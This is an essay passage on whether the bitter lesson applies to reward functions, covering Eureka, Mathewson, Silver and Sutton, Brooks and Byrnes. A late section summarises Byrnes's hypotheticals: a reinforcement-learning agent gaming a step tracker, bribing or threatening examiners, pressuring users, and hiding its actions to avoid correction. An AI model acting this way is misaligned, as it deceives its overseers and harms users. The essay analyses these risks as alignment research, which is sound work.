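In these systems, the language model writes the shaping terms and sets their weights, which engineers used to find by trial and error. People still define success and, for real robots, list the things to penalise. The *Eureka* experiments compared reward code only with other reward code and with the task score. A fairer test of the code itself would give a reward network and a code-writing language model the same simulator, selection score and number of training runs.

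## Does the bitter lesson apply to reward functions at all?

In Eureka and similar systems, a language model writes the shaping terms, but people still define success. Mathewson wants engineers to stop hand-coding both the shaping terms and the definition of success. "We must apply the bitter lesson to reward design," he writes. He quotes Alan Turing's 1945 remark that computing would speed up enormously once people removed the "human brake".

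His practical argument is that there are too many tasks to write a reward for each one. Researchers could write rewards for Go or Dota 2 because people had built those worlds as programs. A kitchen isn't a program, and if an engineer has to write a reward for every new job in it, reinforcement learning will handle few of them.

Sutton's essay gives less support for applying the bitter lesson to reward functions than the slogan suggests. It doesn't mention rewards, and its examples are about a different kind of knowledge.

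### Knowing how and saying what is wanted

In Sutton's examples, researchers competed over how to reach a goal that everyone accepted. Chess programmers all wanted their programs to win by checkmate, and speech recognition researchers all wanted to transcribe the speaker's words correctly. None of them used computation to decide what the goal should be.

A reward formula contains know-how of this sort, and it also defines the goal. The distance terms in the arm's formula supply know-how by rewarding the arm for moving the gripper to the cube and then the cube to the bin. An arm with enough practice could discover this sequence for itself. The success bracket defines the goal as having the cube in the bin, but another owner might want it on a shelf, and the arm could not learn its owner's preference from any amount of practice in a simulator. More computation should therefore make the shaping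 terms unnecessary, but the task terms would still be needed to specify what somebody wants.

Sutton's own textbook makes the same distinction. It advises rewarding what an agent should achieve, not how, and Booth and colleagues begin with this advice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. The textbook's advice is meant to prevent reward hacking rather than wasted computation.

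People can often say what they want without knowing how to get it. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004) gives two examples, master-level chess and running a national power grid. Few people, if any, can do these things well, but people can score an attempt.

One passage in Sutton's essay can be read as extending the bitter lesson to reward functions. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them. His examples are ideas about space, objects and symmetry. What someone means by a tidy kitchen is also in a mind, and a reward function with five terms is a very simple description of it. If his argument covers wishes as well as beliefs, it implies that engineers should stop writing task terms too, though Sutton doesn't draw that conclusion in the essay.

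### Energy, gait and hardware limits

A rough way to sort reward terms is to imagine a learner with unlimited computation and a perfect simulator. A term is a task term if deleting it would lead even this learner to behave in a way that somebody minds. The distance terms and the success bracket are easy to sort this way, but many terms in robot rewards are not.

An energy penalty can express a goal or compensate for a flaw in the simulator, and the code looks the same either way. For an owner who wants the battery to last all day, low energy use is part of the goal. An engineer may instead add the penalty because the simulator models contacts badly and the legs vibrate without it, in which case a better simulator would remove the need for it.

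The jerk penalty is harder to classify. Suppose the arm's owner only cares how many cubes it sorts over the years. Jerky motion matters because it wears out the gears, so an ideal learner could learn to move smoothly without the penalty. But if the gears fail after 500 hours of rough use, the failure is 36 million steps away at 20 steps per second. With γ = 0.99 it has virtually no influence, and γ would have to be within about 0.00000002 of 1 for the failure to count at even half its value. The learner would also have to wear out many gearboxes, real or simulated. The penalty is know-how in principle, but engineers will probably need it for a long time.

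A reward term that defines part of the task can also look like advice on how to do it. In the textbook chapter, a recycling robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The −3 represents the trouble of the rescue, which is otherwise missing from the reward, but it can look like a hint to recharge in time. In the textbook's model, a rescue also recharges the battery, so without the penalty, searching with a low battery would always be better than driving home to charge.

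A natural-looking gait may be a way to save energy, in which case a learner penalized for using energy should find it on its own. But most viewers in Ma and colleagues' test preferred a humanoid that ran more slowly, so they wanted something the speed score didn't measure.

Hardware limits need not be in the reward. In 2008, İpek, Mutlu and colleagues designed a learning controller for computer memory. Its reward was 1 for each command that read or wrote data and 0 for any other. Memory chips have strict timing rules, and breaking them can corrupt the data. The designers left these rules out of the reward and instead offered the learner only commands that obeyed them. In simulation, the controller performed 19% better on average than a leading conventional one. Its reward had only one term, so counting reward terms would miss the hardware knowledge built into the choice of allowed commands.

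In 2012, Mukundan and Martínez extended this work to other aims, including energy efficiency, and used genetic algorithms to derive more complex rewards. A reward can become more complex simply because people want the machine to meet more goals.

### Learning what people want

Task terms don't have to be formulas written by an engineer, and Mathewson's case is strongest on this point. Escontrela's team used recordings of a dog to get a robot to move naturally, and annotators taught Hopper to do a backflip without anyone defining a backflip.

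He expects people to keep providing rewards. He considers whether agents could evolve their own, as animals did, and thinks this might work but would take a long time, and people would still have to judge the result. He wants people to stop translating their wishes into code, and suggests collecting massive datasets and training reward models on them instead. People could supply goal states, rank attempts, or watch an attempt and describe what it achieved.

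Mathewson sees a reason to learn rewards even when a robot has enough data to imitate. By imitating, he argues, an agent learns which actions to take in similar situations, while the underlying reward may capture something more fundamental. He also admits that people disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements, so the models would have to keep adapting.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are much less keen on human judgement. They argue that when an expert approves or rejects an agent's action before seeing its consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They call such rewards prejudgement and want to replace them with grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material.

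People can still provide a grounded reward by reporting a consequence, such as when a user says that a cake tasted good. An expert who approves the recipe is judging the cake before anyone has tasted it. Comparisons of robot clips fall in between. The annotator sees what the robot did, but a two-second clip of a grasp usually ends before anyone knows whether the cube will reach the bin.

Since no single signal covers everything a user might ask for, Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the request. For "improve my fitness", it might return a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Learning then happens on two levels:

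1. The agent learns to maximise the current combination of signals.
2. The user reports how satisfied they are, and the program adjusts the combination to raise satisfaction.

A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of independent practice.

In a footnote, they add that one can treat the user's feedback as the real reward, and the combination of signals as an intrinsic reward that the program builds to serve it. This is very close to the optimal-reward problem of Singh, Lewis and Barto, and to the evolved rewards in Capture the Flag. On this reading, the user's satisfaction is the task term, and heart rate and step counts are shaping terms that the program finds. People no longer have to work out the shaping terms, but they still have to convey what they want by reporting whether they are getting it.

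The chapter is a sketch and includes no experiment on the reward network. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Its investor Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is guided by the chapter and trains agents without any human data. That is a plan rather than a result, and even without human data, someone still has to choose the environment and its reward.

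### The human work that moves elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the celebrated learning systems were full of human design. People built convolution into vision networks so that the networks wouldn't have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the architecture and training regime.

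Brooks's point about labels matters most for rewards. He describes a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign. No person would do this, because stop signs are red. Designers could build in a stage that recovers an object's true colour under different lighting, or collect a vast training set with labels that teach the same thing. Brooks considers the labels "just as much building knowledge in", and calls it sleight of hand to count training on them as success without human input. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarizes Brooks as denying that these were ever cases of pure search and learning.

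Brooks was writing about vision, but his objection also applies to learned rewards, where people contribute through the labels and the instructions to annotators.

Still, it can matter a great deal whether people write rewards or label data. Judging folded shirts takes no knowledge of robotics, and the same labels can serve many tasks. Brooks's standard is the total cost of a solution, so the comparison should count all the hours of human work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team spends 10,000 hours collecting and labelling data for a general reward model, plus two hours per task checking it, and that a hand-written reward takes 40 hours per task. The model saves work only after about 263 tasks. Brooks would be right about a laboratory with one robot and three tasks, but he might well be wrong about a company that wants a robot to do every household chore.

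The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. In 2019 Sutton credited the success of speech recognition partly to learning on huge training sets, so his argument allowed human input to move into the data. By 2025, he and Silver were describing human data as a limit. Sutton is now closer to Brooks than the original exchange suggests, since both hold that human knowledge persists in the data. Brooks concludes that people are indispensable, while Silver and Sutton conclude that agents should get their data from the world.

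Brooks also argued that computation was becoming too expensive and chips were improving more slowly. This argument no longer holds up well for walking robots, since Seo's team can train them in 15 minutes.

### When the learner gets stronger

Learned task terms also raise a problem unrelated to the amount of human work they require. With more computation, a learner can search more and needs less guidance, which makes it easier to remove shaping terms. But more search also makes the learner better at exploiting errors in whatever defines success.

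The more behaviours a learner can choose from, the more its reward model is likely to overrate the one it picks. Suppose a learner has 100 equally good behaviours to choose from, and the reward model misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The learner picks the behaviour with the highest score, which the model overrates by about 2.5 on average. With a million behaviours, this rises to about 4.9, and the model's errors would have to shrink by roughly half to bring it back to 2.5. Real errors can be worse than random ones. RoboReward, for example, repeatedly gave full marks for picking up the wrong object.

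Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, takes this worry much further. He works on giving future reinforcement-learning agents good motives, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably be this kind of agent, but he thinks the reward they propose would fail badly.

If the fitness reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward uses exam results, the agent can bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to pressure the user. He thinks adjusting the combination doesn't help because every available combination has this problem, and he compares a reward with 100 adjustable weights to a "100-dimensional snake pit".

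Silver and Sutton say that people can often correct misaligned rewards by trial and error, because the reward can change when people show concern, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes accepts that this works now, since engineers already design rewards this way, and he expects it to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while. But he argues that it will stop working once an agent can foresee being corrected and plan to avoid it, for example by hiding what it is doing.

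The robot experiments can't settle the dispute. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation while people kept labelling, which is encouraging for Silver and Sutton, but an Atari agent can't hide its intentions from an annotator. Byrnes's claim that every combination is dangerous isn't proven either. He supports it with examples and a challenge to propose a reward he can't find a way to game. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who says the problem is solved, but it would be hard to meet with almost any short description of a goal.

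In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes asks researchers to study how to design reward functions. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He uses a penalty for lying to show why reward design is difficult. A program can penalise only the lies it detects, so in practice it penalises the agent for being caught.

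The same goes for an arm with a camera, where a penalty for dropping things only penalises drops in the camera's view. A companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), suggests rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent's network as well as on its outward behaviour. Byrnes thinks human social instincts work in a similar way, but he has no finished design for such rewards.

He says a good reward may well have parameters that only experiments can set, just as people differ in the strength of their drives and do badly at either extreme. But researchers first need theory to find a family of reward functions that contains some good ones. Capture the Flag divided the work this way on a small scale. A person chose the 13 events and evolution set their weights, so the search couldn't have found a good reward that depended on other events.

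Byrnes therefore wants people to think more about rewards, while Mathewson wants them to hand-code less of them. These aims are compatible because Byrnes isn't asking for more hand-coded reward terms for distances and torques.

### Tasks without a measurable result

This matters less if most tasks come with a reliable test of success. Silver and Sutton think the world has plenty of signals, and list dozens, from profit and error rates to distance and energy use. Some of these signals will be too sparse to learn from easily, but more computation could fix that, as it did in board games.

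The bitter lesson doesn't help when there is no measure of success. Mathewson thinks that much intelligent behaviour is something "we'll know when we see it", and that interaction with people is the only form of evaluation nobody can remove. *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, makes a similar point about the 2019 exchange, observing that the metric matches the real goal in speech recognition but not when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence".

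Shirt folding is an ordinary task with a vague goal, and no instrument measures whether a shirt is well folded. Silver and Sutton could answer that the owner's report after looking at the shirt would be a grounded reward. If each report takes five seconds, 10,000 attempts need about 14 hours of somebody's attention. A company could pay someone to do this for one garment, but a household would not put up with it. A reward model trained on earlier reports would save most of that time, but it would make errors that the learner could exploit. For many household tasks, then, an outcome test exists in principle, but people's time limits how often it can be run.

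### What each position predicts

Most of these writers made no forecast about robot reward terms, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Expected change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation removes know-how only | Shaping terms disappear where practice is plentiful, and people go on specifying the task | Shaping terms that stay necessary despite ample practice and good simulators |
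| Mathewson | Reward models trained on human judgements replace hand-written terms of both kinds | Teams with good reward models that still write a formula for each new task |
| Silver and Sutton | Programs combine measured signals, and occasional feedback keeps the combination on course | Common tasks with no usable signal, or gaming that feedback fails to correct |
| Brooks | Formulas shrink while the work moves to labels, architectures and training set-ups | A steep fall in total human hours per new skill |
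| Byrnes | Trial and error works on today's agents and fails on far more capable ones | A reward that very capable agents demonstrably can't exploit |

Several of these positions could explain a reward function with fewer terms. Sutton's supporters could credit computation, and Brooks could point out that engineers now choose friction ranges for the simulator instead. Which kind of term disappears is more informative. If teams drop distance bonuses as training gets faster but keep penalties for hard landings, that favours the distinction between terms that encode know-how and terms that encode what people want. If they drop the landing penalties too, it matters whether a better simulator made them unnecessary, a reward model learned them, or somebody moved the limit into the controller.
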